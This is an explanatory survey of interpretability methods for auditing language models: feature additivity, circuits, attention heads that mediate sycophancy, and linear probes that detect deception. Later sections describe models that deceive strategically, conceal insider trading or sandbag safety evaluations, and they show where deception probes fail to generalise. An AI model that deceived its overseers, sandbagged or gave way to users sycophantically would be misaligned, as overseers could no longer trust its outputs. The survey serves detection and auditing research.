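The SAE Additivity Residual, from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measures how well separate feature effects predict joint ones. For each prompt, they proceed as follows:

1. Select the 16 SAE features with the largest activations at one layer.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, giving each feature an even chance, and subtract the contributions of the others. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
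3. Run the rest of the model and record one number, such as the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.
4. Repeat this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.
5. Use 256 of the results to fit an additive model, which has a constant and one coefficient for each feature.
6. Use the model to predict the other 128 results.

The residual is the share of variance that the additive model leaves unexplained:

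residual = mean of (actual − predicted)² / variance of the actual results

A value of 0 means that the feature effects are additive. A second model also includes a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs, which shows how much of the residual comes from pairs.

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for 18 settings in all. The median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so additive models explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variance. Adding terms for pairs improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 settings, raising its average correlation with the true ranking from 0.978 to 0.996.

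These small residuals could mean that the later layers respond almost linearly to any change. To test this, they mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same total and the same range of possible directions. The original SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in every setting, though sometimes only negligibly. The medians were 0.022 and 0.120 for subject–verb agreement in the Mistral model, but 0.065 and 0.066 in a number-comparison task.

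Additivity was weaker for interventions at early layers, which leave more later layers to respond to the change. In Mistral, the residual for factual recall was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.055 at layer 24. Larger interventions also tended to be less additive. Removing only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine settings.

Effects were much less additive in a steering experiment by Ma and colleagues, who added 16 feature directions at different layers and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and a model that also included pairwise interactions left 39%.

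In the main experiment, all but 16 of the SAE's thousands of features keep their normal values throughout. If a concept is spread across hundreds of weak features, few or none of them might be among the 16.

A low residual also doesn't guarantee that single effects sum to the joint effect. Suppose each of the 200 features in the interview model adds 0.005 by itself, and each pair adds another 0.00005 when both features are present. The 19,900 pairs contribute about 1.0, which brings the joint effect to about 2.0. The effects of restoring each feature by itself sum to 1.0, while the effects of removing each by itself sum to about 3.0. The additivity residual for all 200 features would still be below 0.001.

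The residual is low because a random subset nearly always contains about 100 features. Each feature therefore has about the same number of partners every time, and the additive model includes their average influence in that feature's coefficient. The fitted coefficients are about 0.01 each and correctly sum to 2.0. An auditor with enough compute for the runs will get a better breakdown from random subsets than from single removals.

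### Circuits with no necessary connection

Many interpretability researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that can produce a behaviour even when the researchers replace the activity in the rest of the model. *Circuit Condensation*, by Senthil Kumar (2026), shows how little single removals can reveal about a circuit. The method repeatedly cuts a model's least important connections and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original outputs through the connections that remain. Senthil Kumar applied it to four tasks in eight models and obtained circuits of 3 to 1,976 connections.

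The tasks were identifying who receives something in a sentence, matching a verb to its subject, repeating a sequence, and completing the documentation of a computer program (the "docstring" task). The table gives median accuracy after removing the whole circuit or a random set of connections of the same size.

| Task | Intact | Circuit removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
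| Verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repetition | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

In circuits with at most eight connections, removing any one of them typically lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. In the largest docstring circuit, no single removal lowered accuracy that much. For large circuits, Senthil Kumar estimated the share of necessary connections from a sample of 120, which could have missed a few. An auditor who removed connections only one at a time would have missed a circuit that the task depends on.

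These circuits come from models with extra training that concentrated the behaviour, so they may not match the circuits in the original models. But the problem was worse in the original models, where the median share of individually necessary connections was zero in circuits of matching accuracy.

Senthil Kumar also removed connections in pairs, using 169,476 ablations across 48 runs. Every circuit, including those with only three connections, contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two connections' separate effects.

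Redundancy also means that a search can return different circuits for the same behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models. They varied how common the copied words were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure, even between repetitions with equally common words. However, connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

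Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the differences to the search, which removes connections that seem dispensable. If either of two connections is enough, the search can remove one and must then keep the other, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the circuits for those rules. For the copying task, the tests could have missed advantages of less than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

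They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search rejected, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Many evaluations do this. An auditor should test exactly the parts named in the report and describe them as one sufficient set, since others may exist.

The size of the units is another difficulty. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored the parts of five models on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that scored in the top 10% on at least half the examples.

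| Measure | Heads and perceptron blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but they covered little of what the model used on any one example. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so they didn't resolve the trade-off. Another scoring method produced the same contrast, though its circuits overlapped little with the first method's.

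Averaging across applicants can hide this inconsistency and make concentrated influence look diffuse. Suppose each of 200 features has the concept's whole effect of 1.0, but only for a different 0.5% of applicants. Every feature then has an average effect of 0.005, as in the interview model, even though only one feature matters for each applicant. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by calculating the effective number of features for each applicant before averaging.

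### Cumulative removal

An auditor can combine these tests by removing progressively larger groups of features:

1. Rank the features by their estimated effects, using one set of applications.
2. On other applications, remove the top feature, then the top 5, 20, 50 and so on, by inserting values from the copy with the concept changed.
3. Restore the same groups in the opposite run.
4. Repeat the removals with random groups of the same size.
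5. Compare each group's joint effect with the sum of its single effects.

Using separate applications for the ranking matters because the highest estimates are partly due to chance. Replacing feature values with those from the changed copy also targets the concept better than setting them to zero, since each feature may carry other information that the decision depends on.

The table shows what the auditor would see if the SAE had 16,384 features and the concept's total effect were 1.0. In the "surplus" model, 200 features carry the concept, but any 100 of them are enough for the full effect. Once only 100 remain, removing each additional feature lowers the logit by 0.01. The ranking is correct in every case.

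| Features removed | One strong feature | 200 weak features | 200 with a surplus | Random group, 200 weak features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.012 |

An auditor who stopped after removing 100 features would find no effect in the surplus model. Restoring features reveals the influence much sooner, because the first one adds 0.01 and 100 give the full effect. The surplus also affects the ranking, since single removals and plain gradients score every feature at zero, while integrated gradients give each carrier 0.005. If backups become active only after a removal, the auditor should also rank the remaining features again after each round.

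Features with opposing effects produce a different curve. If half the interview model's weights are reversed and the auditor restores the features with positive effects first, the logit rises by 0.5 over the first 100 features and returns to its starting point over the next 100. Ranking features by absolute effect size would mix positive and negative effects and could hide this rise and fall.

The random groups test whether the ranking is better than chance, since removing enough of a network will damage any decision. Li and Subramani matched their random groups to the ranked ones by type as well as number of components, so that perceptron blocks weren't compared with attention heads. For SAE features, it also makes sense to match the layer and how often the features are active. With 19 random groups, a ranking no better than chance would still beat all of them 5% of the time. Li and Subramani's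 Boolean logic task shows why this control is needed, because much the same components recurred across examples, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones.

Comparing the sum of single effects with the joint effect works best within one layer and on the logit. Across layers, the sum can count the same influence repeatedly. If a signal passes through one neuron in each of 12 layers, patching any one of them may reproduce the full effect, which would make the sum 12 times too large. If the comparison uses final decisions instead of the logit, removing one feature or component may change nothing because few applicants are close enough to the threshold.

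When features in the same layer are removed one at a time, a total effect smaller than that of removing them together suggests redundancy, while a larger total suggests that the features depend on one another. Restoring features should show the opposite pattern. With many weak features, the auditor also needs to estimate the error in the total, because a small bias in every measurement can add up to what looks like an interaction.

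The same procedure works for attention heads, including those linked to sycophancy. Researchers can instead remove a direction or subspace that represents the concept, which avoids having to choose individual features.

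## Tracing sycophancy through attention heads

A chatbot is sycophantic when it sacrifices accuracy to go along with a user. The simplest case to analyse is a factual question that a model answers correctly until the user endorses a wrong answer. Here the concept is the user's stated opinion, the decision is the model's answer, and an experimenter can add or delete the opinion by editing one sentence. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used such questions to trace the opinion's effect through the attention heads of three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

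### Three versions of each question

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, including (B) hydrogen and (D) helium, and helium is correct. The plain prompt contains only the question and its options. The opinion prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The label-swapped prompt states no opinion but swaps the letters B and D, so helium becomes option B. Each prompt stops partway through the model's reply, so that the model writes an answer letter next.

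| Prompt | User's opinion | Letter for helium | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | D | D, helium |
| Opinion | B | D | B, hydrogen |
| Label-swapped | none | B | B, helium |

Swapping the answer labels and adding the user's opinion both change the model's answer from D to B, but only the opinion makes the answer wrong. The label swap therefore serves as a control. It helps distinguish heads that carry the user's opinion, which should matter only in the opinion prompt, from heads that help fetch the letter of whichever answer the model gives, which should matter in both prompts.

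Chen and colleagues started with 2,476 questions on science, medicine and engineering from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They kept a question only if the model met four conditions:

1. It answers the plain prompt correctly.
2. It still picks the right answer when that answer trades letters with each wrong option in turn.
3. It still picks the right answer when the texts trade places and the letters stay put.
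4. It prefers a wrong option to the right one after the user endorses it, for at least one of the three wrong options.

The two swapping conditions exclude questions for which the model may have memorised a letter. If several wrong opinions succeed, the experiment uses the one that shifts the logits most.

Llama met the fourth condition on 32.8% of the questions where it met the first three. By construction, Llama answers every question in the final sample sycophantically. The experiment can show how an opinion changes the answer when it does, but it leaves out the questions where an opinion moved the logits without changing the answer.

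### Measuring how much of the shift a head carries

Let Δ be the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the answer it switches to. When Chen and colleagues insert a value from the plain run into the opinion run, they report

normalised logit difference = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Suppose D leads B by 4 logits in the plain run and B leads D by 1 in the opinion run, so the opinion has shifted the difference by 5. If patching one head puts D back in front by 0.5, the result is (0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.3. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, 1 means it undid the whole shift, and a negative value means it pushed the answer further towards the opinion. In mediation analysis, this measure is the share of the total effect that disappears when the head can no longer respond to the opinion. The same formula applies to the label swap, with the swapped run in place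 of the opinion run.

Chen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last position in the prompt, one layer at a time. In Llama, patches into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, which is where the model starts to retrieve an answer. Patches into the opinion run began to have an effect around layer 12, so the opinion reaches the last position several layers before the model has selected an answer letter. The corresponding boundary is layer 17 in Mistral and layer 27 in Gemma.

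Chen and colleagues then patched the heads one at a time. Among Llama's heads after the boundary, a head's effect in the opinion run correlated strongly with its effect in the label-swapped run (r = 0.85). These heads retrieve answers in general, including sycophantic ones. Before the boundary the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, which they call opinion heads, had a large effect only in the opinion run.

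An auditor with only the plain and opinion prompts would have listed both kinds of head together, because both affect the sycophantic answer. Removing the retrieval heads would presumably damage honest answers too.

Probes supported the distinction between opinion heads and retrieval heads. A probe on the opinion heads could decode which answer the user had endorsed, but not the correct answer with much accuracy. A probe on the retrieval heads could decode whichever answer the model was about to give. Chen and colleagues also moved head outputs between unrelated trivia questions. A retrieval head's output made the other question's wrong answer much more likely, while an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. An opinion head seems to hold something like a pointer to the user's choice, which means little outside its own prompt.

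### Four heads in Llama, more in Mistral and Gemma

Chen and colleagues patched the opinion heads cumulatively, starting with the strongest, to see how many heads the effect depends on. They also ablated single heads by setting them to zero, and the last two columns show the results.

| Model | Heads patched | Sycophantic answers left | Most answers corrected by zeroing one head | Largest loss on plain prompts |
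|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 13.1% | | |

In Llama and Mistral, patching further heads changed little. Gemma needed 20 heads to get as low as Llama did with four, but that is still under 5% of the 448 candidate heads up to its boundary layer. None of the three models looks like the interview model with its 200 equal features.

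However, the percentages count answers, and an answer can flip back long before the opinion's influence is gone. In the example above, undoing 0.3 of the shift was enough to restore helium. So a fall from 100% to 13.5% doesn't mean that four heads carry 86.5% of the influence. The remaining influence could run through many weaker heads without changing many answers. Checking this would require a cumulative curve in logits.

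Adding up the single-head effects doesn't help, since a sum across layers can count the same influence more than once. In a variant of the experiment with slightly different wording, Llama's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, so their effects sum to 1.16, more than the entire shift.

All of these patches remove the opinion from a run that contains it. Chen and colleagues did not report the reverse test, patching the opinion heads into a run without the opinion. That test could show whether the heads in Mistral and Gemma each contribute part of the effect or can substitute for one another.

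### Why the two rankings differ

Chen and colleagues patch heads cumulatively in order of their patching effect. When they zero heads cumulatively, they order them by a different score, which is the sum of the model's accuracy on plain prompts and its accuracy on opinion prompts when only that candidate head is zeroed.

This is because a head can have several functions. Patching changes only the part of its output that depends on the opinion, while zeroing removes its entire output.

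Suppose head A carries 0.30 of the opinion's effect and also helps the model read the question, while head B carries 0.15 and does nothing else. Zeroing A might correct 40% of the sycophantic answers but spoil 30% of the plain ones, for a net gain of 10 points. Zeroing B might correct 20% and spoil 1%, for a net gain of 19 points, so ablation would rank B first even though patching ranks A first.

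An auditor tracing how the user's opinion reaches the answer should use the patching ranking. The ablation ranking is for an engineer who wants to reduce sycophancy without breaking the model, and a head can rank low on it and still carry the opinion. Zeroing heads also has the side effects that Rushing and Nanda described.

### Other phrasings, and "Are you sure?"

If the opinion heads merely copied a letter from the prompt, they would be of little interest. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the single-head patches with other kinds of prompt and compared the early heads' effects with the original ones. These are the results for Llama:

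| Prompt | Correlation with original effects | Top 10 heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia question without lettered options | 0.85 | 8 |
| User objects to a correct answer and proposes another | 0.73 | 8 |
| User describes the wrong answer without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| User only asks "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The third row is the best evidence against copying, because the opinion and the answer share no words. The same heads respond to an opinion however the user phrases it, as long as it identifies an answer.

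When the user expresses doubt without proposing an alternative, a substantially different set of heads matters. Some of them had negative effects when the user proposed an answer and positive effects when the user only expressed doubt. Probes could read the original correct answer from several of these heads after the objection, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads suppress it. The two sets still overlap in Llama, where the lists of ten heads share four, far more than the average of about 0.2 for two random lists of ten from its 544 early heads. Mistral showed a similar pattern. Gemma changed its answer on only 0.8% of questions, which left 12 usable examples.

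In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of doubt in two smaller models. They trained probes to distinguish replies where the model abandoned a correct answer from replies where it kept the answer. In Gemma-3-4B, probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLP blocks. Among the attention heads, only probes on a small group in the middle layers were highly accurate.

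They then steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations during a run. The table shows how often the models changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after the user challenged it, with random directions as a control.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
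| Perceptron blocks, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Perceptron blocks, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the perceptron blocks did no better than a random push, even though the probes were excellent. In Llama, steering the attention heads lowered the rate by 27 points, but a random push to the heads lowered it by 9, so only about 18 points are due to the probe's direction.

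Genadi and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy signal is concentrated in a few attention heads and diffuse in the perceptron blocks and residual stream. But once a few heads have written a signal into the residual stream, a probe can read it at every later layer. High probe accuracy in many places therefore doesn't distinguish a concentrated source from hundreds of weak ones.

### Heads shared with lying

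The heads identified depend on which prompts are compared. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked heads by how much their output changed between two sets of prompts. For sycophancy, the user stated a wrong opinion in one set and a right one in the other. For lying, one set contained false statements and the other true ones. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%.

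Chen and colleagues object that these heads probably track truth and not opinion. This is a good objection, because both of Pandey's sycophancy prompts contain an opinion, so comparing them largely excludes heads that respond to the presence of any opinion. The prompts differ in whether the opinion is correct, which is also the difference between a true and a false statement.

One of Pandey's results fits this reading. Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left accuracy on true-or-false questions at about 70%. If these heads carried the user's opinion, zeroing them should have lowered sycophancy, as it did for Chen and colleagues. Pandey instead interprets the heads as carrying a signal that the statement is wrong, with the model agreeing despite that signal. But zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 points, so neither account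 explains every model.

The overlap also depends on how the heads are ranked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lists shared 21 of 32 heads when Pandey ranked them by how much their output changed, but 3 of 15 when the ranking was based on patching. A head's output can change a lot even if later layers make little use of the change.

Finding that two behaviours share heads doesn't establish a shared mechanism without a comparison of what the heads write. The same head may write different things for each behaviour. Pandey found that many of the top heads for factual errors were also top heads for opinions with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but their combined output pointed in almost perpendicular directions in the two cases. Genadi and colleagues likewise found that 32% of their top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for truthfulness, but the two directions were slightly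 opposed (average cosine −0.22). Steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate but didn't stop the model from abandoning correct ones. Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format.

### Large attention shifts with no effect

Genadi and colleagues found that their sycophancy-related heads concentrated their attention on the user's objection and the model's apology. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) shows why such patterns need a causal check before researchers use them to identify the heads responsible for sycophancy.

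One study prompted Gemma-2-9B with 948 descriptions of social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report, and told it to play one of three sycophantic characters. One character agrees out of warmth, another flatters to gain approval, and the third yields to avoid conflict. Of the 96 heads examined, head 12 in layer 26 changed its attention most between the sycophantic characters and a neutral one, but removing it barely changed the output. None of six measures, mostly of attention patterns, singled out head 7 in layer 30, yet removing it changed the output far more for the sycophantic characters than for the neutral one. An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what it writes or whether later parts of the model use it.

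The three characters also differed in how specialised their heads were. Removing any one of 26 heads disrupted the warm character at least 1.5 times as much as the other two. No head was selective for flattery or conflict avoidance in this way.

Removing attention heads in pairs revealed interactions that single removals miss. Jain and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the model's next-word predictions. For the warm character, removing heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 separately had effects that summed to 0.019, but removing both together had an effect of only 0.004. For heads 3 and 9 in the same layer, the separate effects summed to 0.018, and the joint effect was 0.032.

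Zeroing the ten highest-priority heads together produced between 1.6% and 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a full layer. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that the computation is distributed, but the comparison doesn't establish this because zeroing a layer also removes whatever it contributes to grammar, facts and the current story. Even if one head carried all of the sycophancy, zeroing it could produce only a small percentage of the full layer's effect.

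The same problem affects their test of directions. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards flattery, yet removing the directions for any character caused less than 7% as much disruption as zeroing the layer. Their broader point that a behaviour represented by few directions need not be computed by few heads still holds, because flattery had the most compact set of directions but no dedicated heads.

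### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied directions in a model's activations instead of attention heads. They compared agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. They calculated a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activations without it from the average activations with it.

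In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine fell to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Praise was less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

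The objection to Pandey's comparison applies here too. Part of the separation between agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one may reflect whether the claim is true. The praise result doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that sycophancy has more than one form inside the model.

Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour, so steering along it can change several behaviours at once. An auditor who tested only the averaged direction would wrongly conclude that there was one mechanism.

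These results can't show how many heads or neurons are involved, because any number of them can contribute to one direction, as the 200 features of the interview model do.

### What the degree of concentration depends on

Model size doesn't explain the differences in the number of heads, since Mistral-7B is slightly smaller than Llama-3.1-8B but needed more. Chen and colleagues also compared Llama with its base version, which hasn't had the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both, but the assistant's top ten had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The retrieval heads hardly changed (0.118 and 0.117). Assistant training seems to have strengthened an existing path for opinions.

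Evidence from much larger models is harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of Pandey's 57 shared heads with an average changed sycophancy by 3.5 points, with an interval from −10 to 17. Patching the same heads restored 13.1% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, compared with 0.7% for random heads. Pandey attributes the weak result from replacing the outputs to redundancy. But most of the effect could equally run through heads outside the set, since patching left 87% of the gap.

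Conclusions can reverse when the unit of analysis changes. Perceptron blocks looked like a poor target when Genadi and colleagues steered them whole, but *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found strong effects from individual neurons inside such blocks. In Qwen3.5-2B, removing 20 of about 147,000 neurons cut the rate at which the model gave in to the user from 36.7% to zero. Two neurons accounted for about five changed answers each. The test had only 30 questions, so the true rate could still be as high as 10%. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the rate was still 16.7% after removing 50 neurons. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that a probe on a handful of SAE features detected sycophancy with about 80% accuracy, against 60% for a probe on the raw activations of the same layers. For reducing sycophancy through training, however, the SAE probe worked better in Gemma-2-2B, while the raw activations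 worked better in Gemma-2-9B.

The strongest evidence that sycophancy is concentrated in a few attention heads comes from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested with a user's stated opinion about a factual question. In those tests, between four and 20 heads account for most of the changed answers. Asking "Are you sure?" brings in other heads, and flattery may have no dedicated heads. An auditor who has found the heads involved in one model's response to a stated opinion can use them as a first guess when the same opinion is phrased differently, but needs to search again for another form of sycophancy or another model.

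## Reading deception from activations with probes

In the sycophancy experiments, the user's opinion was a sentence in the prompt, so an experimenter could delete it and rerun the model. Lies can rarely be tested this way. When someone asks a model whether it has a hidden goal, a lying "no" looks the same as an honest one, and the prompt may be the same too. Researchers therefore look for deception in the activations, mostly with probes. A probe can combine hundreds of weak signals, so it is good at finding a concept spread across many features, but it can just as easily find a concept that has no effect on the output.

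### How a probe pools weak signals

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects responses labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model on each, and saves the activations at one layer, often averaged over the words of the response. If h₁ to hₙ are those numbers, the probe estimates

P(deceptive) = σ(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the estimates fit the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself doesn't change. A simpler kind, the difference-in-means probe, sets each weight to the average activation in deceptive responses minus the average in honest ones.

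A probe combines many weak features in a weighted sum. In the interview model, one feature separates the two groups of applicants with an AUROC of 0.53, while the weighted sum of all 200 reaches 0.84. The 0.84 assumes the weights are known, but a probe has to estimate them. With 100 cases per group, a difference-in-means probe estimates each shift of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.14, so each weight is very unreliable on its own. The probe still reaches an AUROC of about 0.72 on new cases, and with 1,000 cases per group it reaches 0.82.

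A probe has to be scored on cases it wasn't trained on. If the researcher randomly shuffles the labels of those 200 applicants, the same kind of probe scores about 0.92 on its training cases and 0.50 on any others. A logistic regression without a penalty could separate the 200 shuffled cases perfectly. The risk of overfitting is greater with real activations because they have thousands of dimensions.

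A shuffled-label check repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and settings, with scrambled labels. If the score on test cases stays above 0.5, information from the test set has leaked into the procedure, perhaps because the researcher tried 40 layers and reported the one that did best on that set.

The check can't detect a probe that has learned a real but irrelevant pattern. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, cite a warning from Hewitt and Liang that a probe may learn the task by itself or exploit surface cues, instead of reading what the model already represents. A control task measures how well the probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy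 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A deception researcher could give each scenario a random label and test the probe on new responses to the same scenarios. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels as on the real ones, it may have memorised the scenarios.

### Decoding without use

In the version of the interview model with half its weights reversed, the concept's average effect on the logit is zero, and the logit separates the groups no better than chance. The probe still reaches 0.84 because the activations are the same as in the original model.

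The probe succeeds because it has its own weights, and its training doesn't require them to resemble the model's. The two sets of weights point in the same direction in the original version (a cosine of 1) and are perpendicular in the reversed version (a cosine of 0).

An auditor can test for this by removing what the probe reads. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (w · h)w

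strips out the part of the activations that lies along it. In the original interview model this eliminates the concept's entire effect of 1.0 on the logit. In the reversed model every applicant's logit stays the same. Removing a random direction is a useful control, and in the original model it lowers the effect by only about 0.005 on average.

A change in the output after removing the probe's direction doesn't necessarily show that the model uses the concept. The original model's logit is the sum of the features, so the removal also erases every other difference between applicants. Inserting the value from the concept-changed copy instead, as in activation patching, affects only the concept's share. An unchanged output can also mislead, because the model might carry the concept along a second direction. Training a new probe after the removal can test for this. If the new probe still finds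 the concept, the unchanged output is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### From instructed lies to strategic deception

The most influential deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple roleplaying scenarios.

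In the instruction pairs described by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the researcher writes the same statement as the model's response to two different instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. The statement might begin "The blue whale is the". The probe must identify which instruction came before the statement. It isn't given the last five tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

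Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still called current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

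A probe's flags call for caution when deception is rare, because most of them can be false. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe detects 95% of lies but also flags 1% of honest answers. Among 100,000 responses, it would flag 95 lies and 999 honest answers.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. The code used the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all chats, but the probe judges a whole response by its average score. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on the roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

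### Lies of another kind

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, tests detectors on lies that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. Detectors that worked on one kind often failed on another, especially where nobody could spot the lie from the transcript alone.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) reran four Liars' Bench tests on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table compares the AUROC of a logistic probe trained on other lies, at about two-thirds of the model's depth, with that of a probe trained on half of the same test set.

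| The model lies about | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same lies |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the probes in the last column read the activations after a follow-up question about deception. The score of 0.13 in the last row means that, given one lie and one honest answer, the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive 87% of the time.

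Diffuse signals are especially vulnerable to confounds in the training data. Suppose lying always shifts 200 features by 0.1 each. In the training data, the lying responses are also roleplay and the honest ones are not, and roleplay shifts one more feature by 2. A difference-in-means probe then gives the roleplay feature 20 times the weight of any other.

| Setting | Probe with the roleplay feature | Probe without it |
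|---|---|---|
| Only the lies are roleplay, as in training | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Neither the lies nor the honest answers are roleplay | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Only the honest answers are roleplay | 0.28 | 0.84 |

Every row contains the genuine signal, but one strong cue masks it, and the probe that looks best in training is the worse choice for deployment.

Yoo and Skapars found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on roleplaying scenarios scored 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869 using only the 100 directions in which the roleplaying activations varied most, so the information was available. They then searched for a subset of those directions on which a roleplay-trained probe would transfer, and 14 directions were enough for 0.832. That search used labelled sandbagging cases, which an auditor wouldn't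 have. When a language model instead chose directions by judging which ones sounded general, the score rose only to 0.662. (On reports that conceal insider trading, the same trick worked much better, raising it from 0.706 to 0.881.)

Natarajan and colleagues tried matching the probe to the type of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer, the training facts and the choice of tokens each explained less than 3%. They therefore wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion and lying under pressure, along with seven control pairs.

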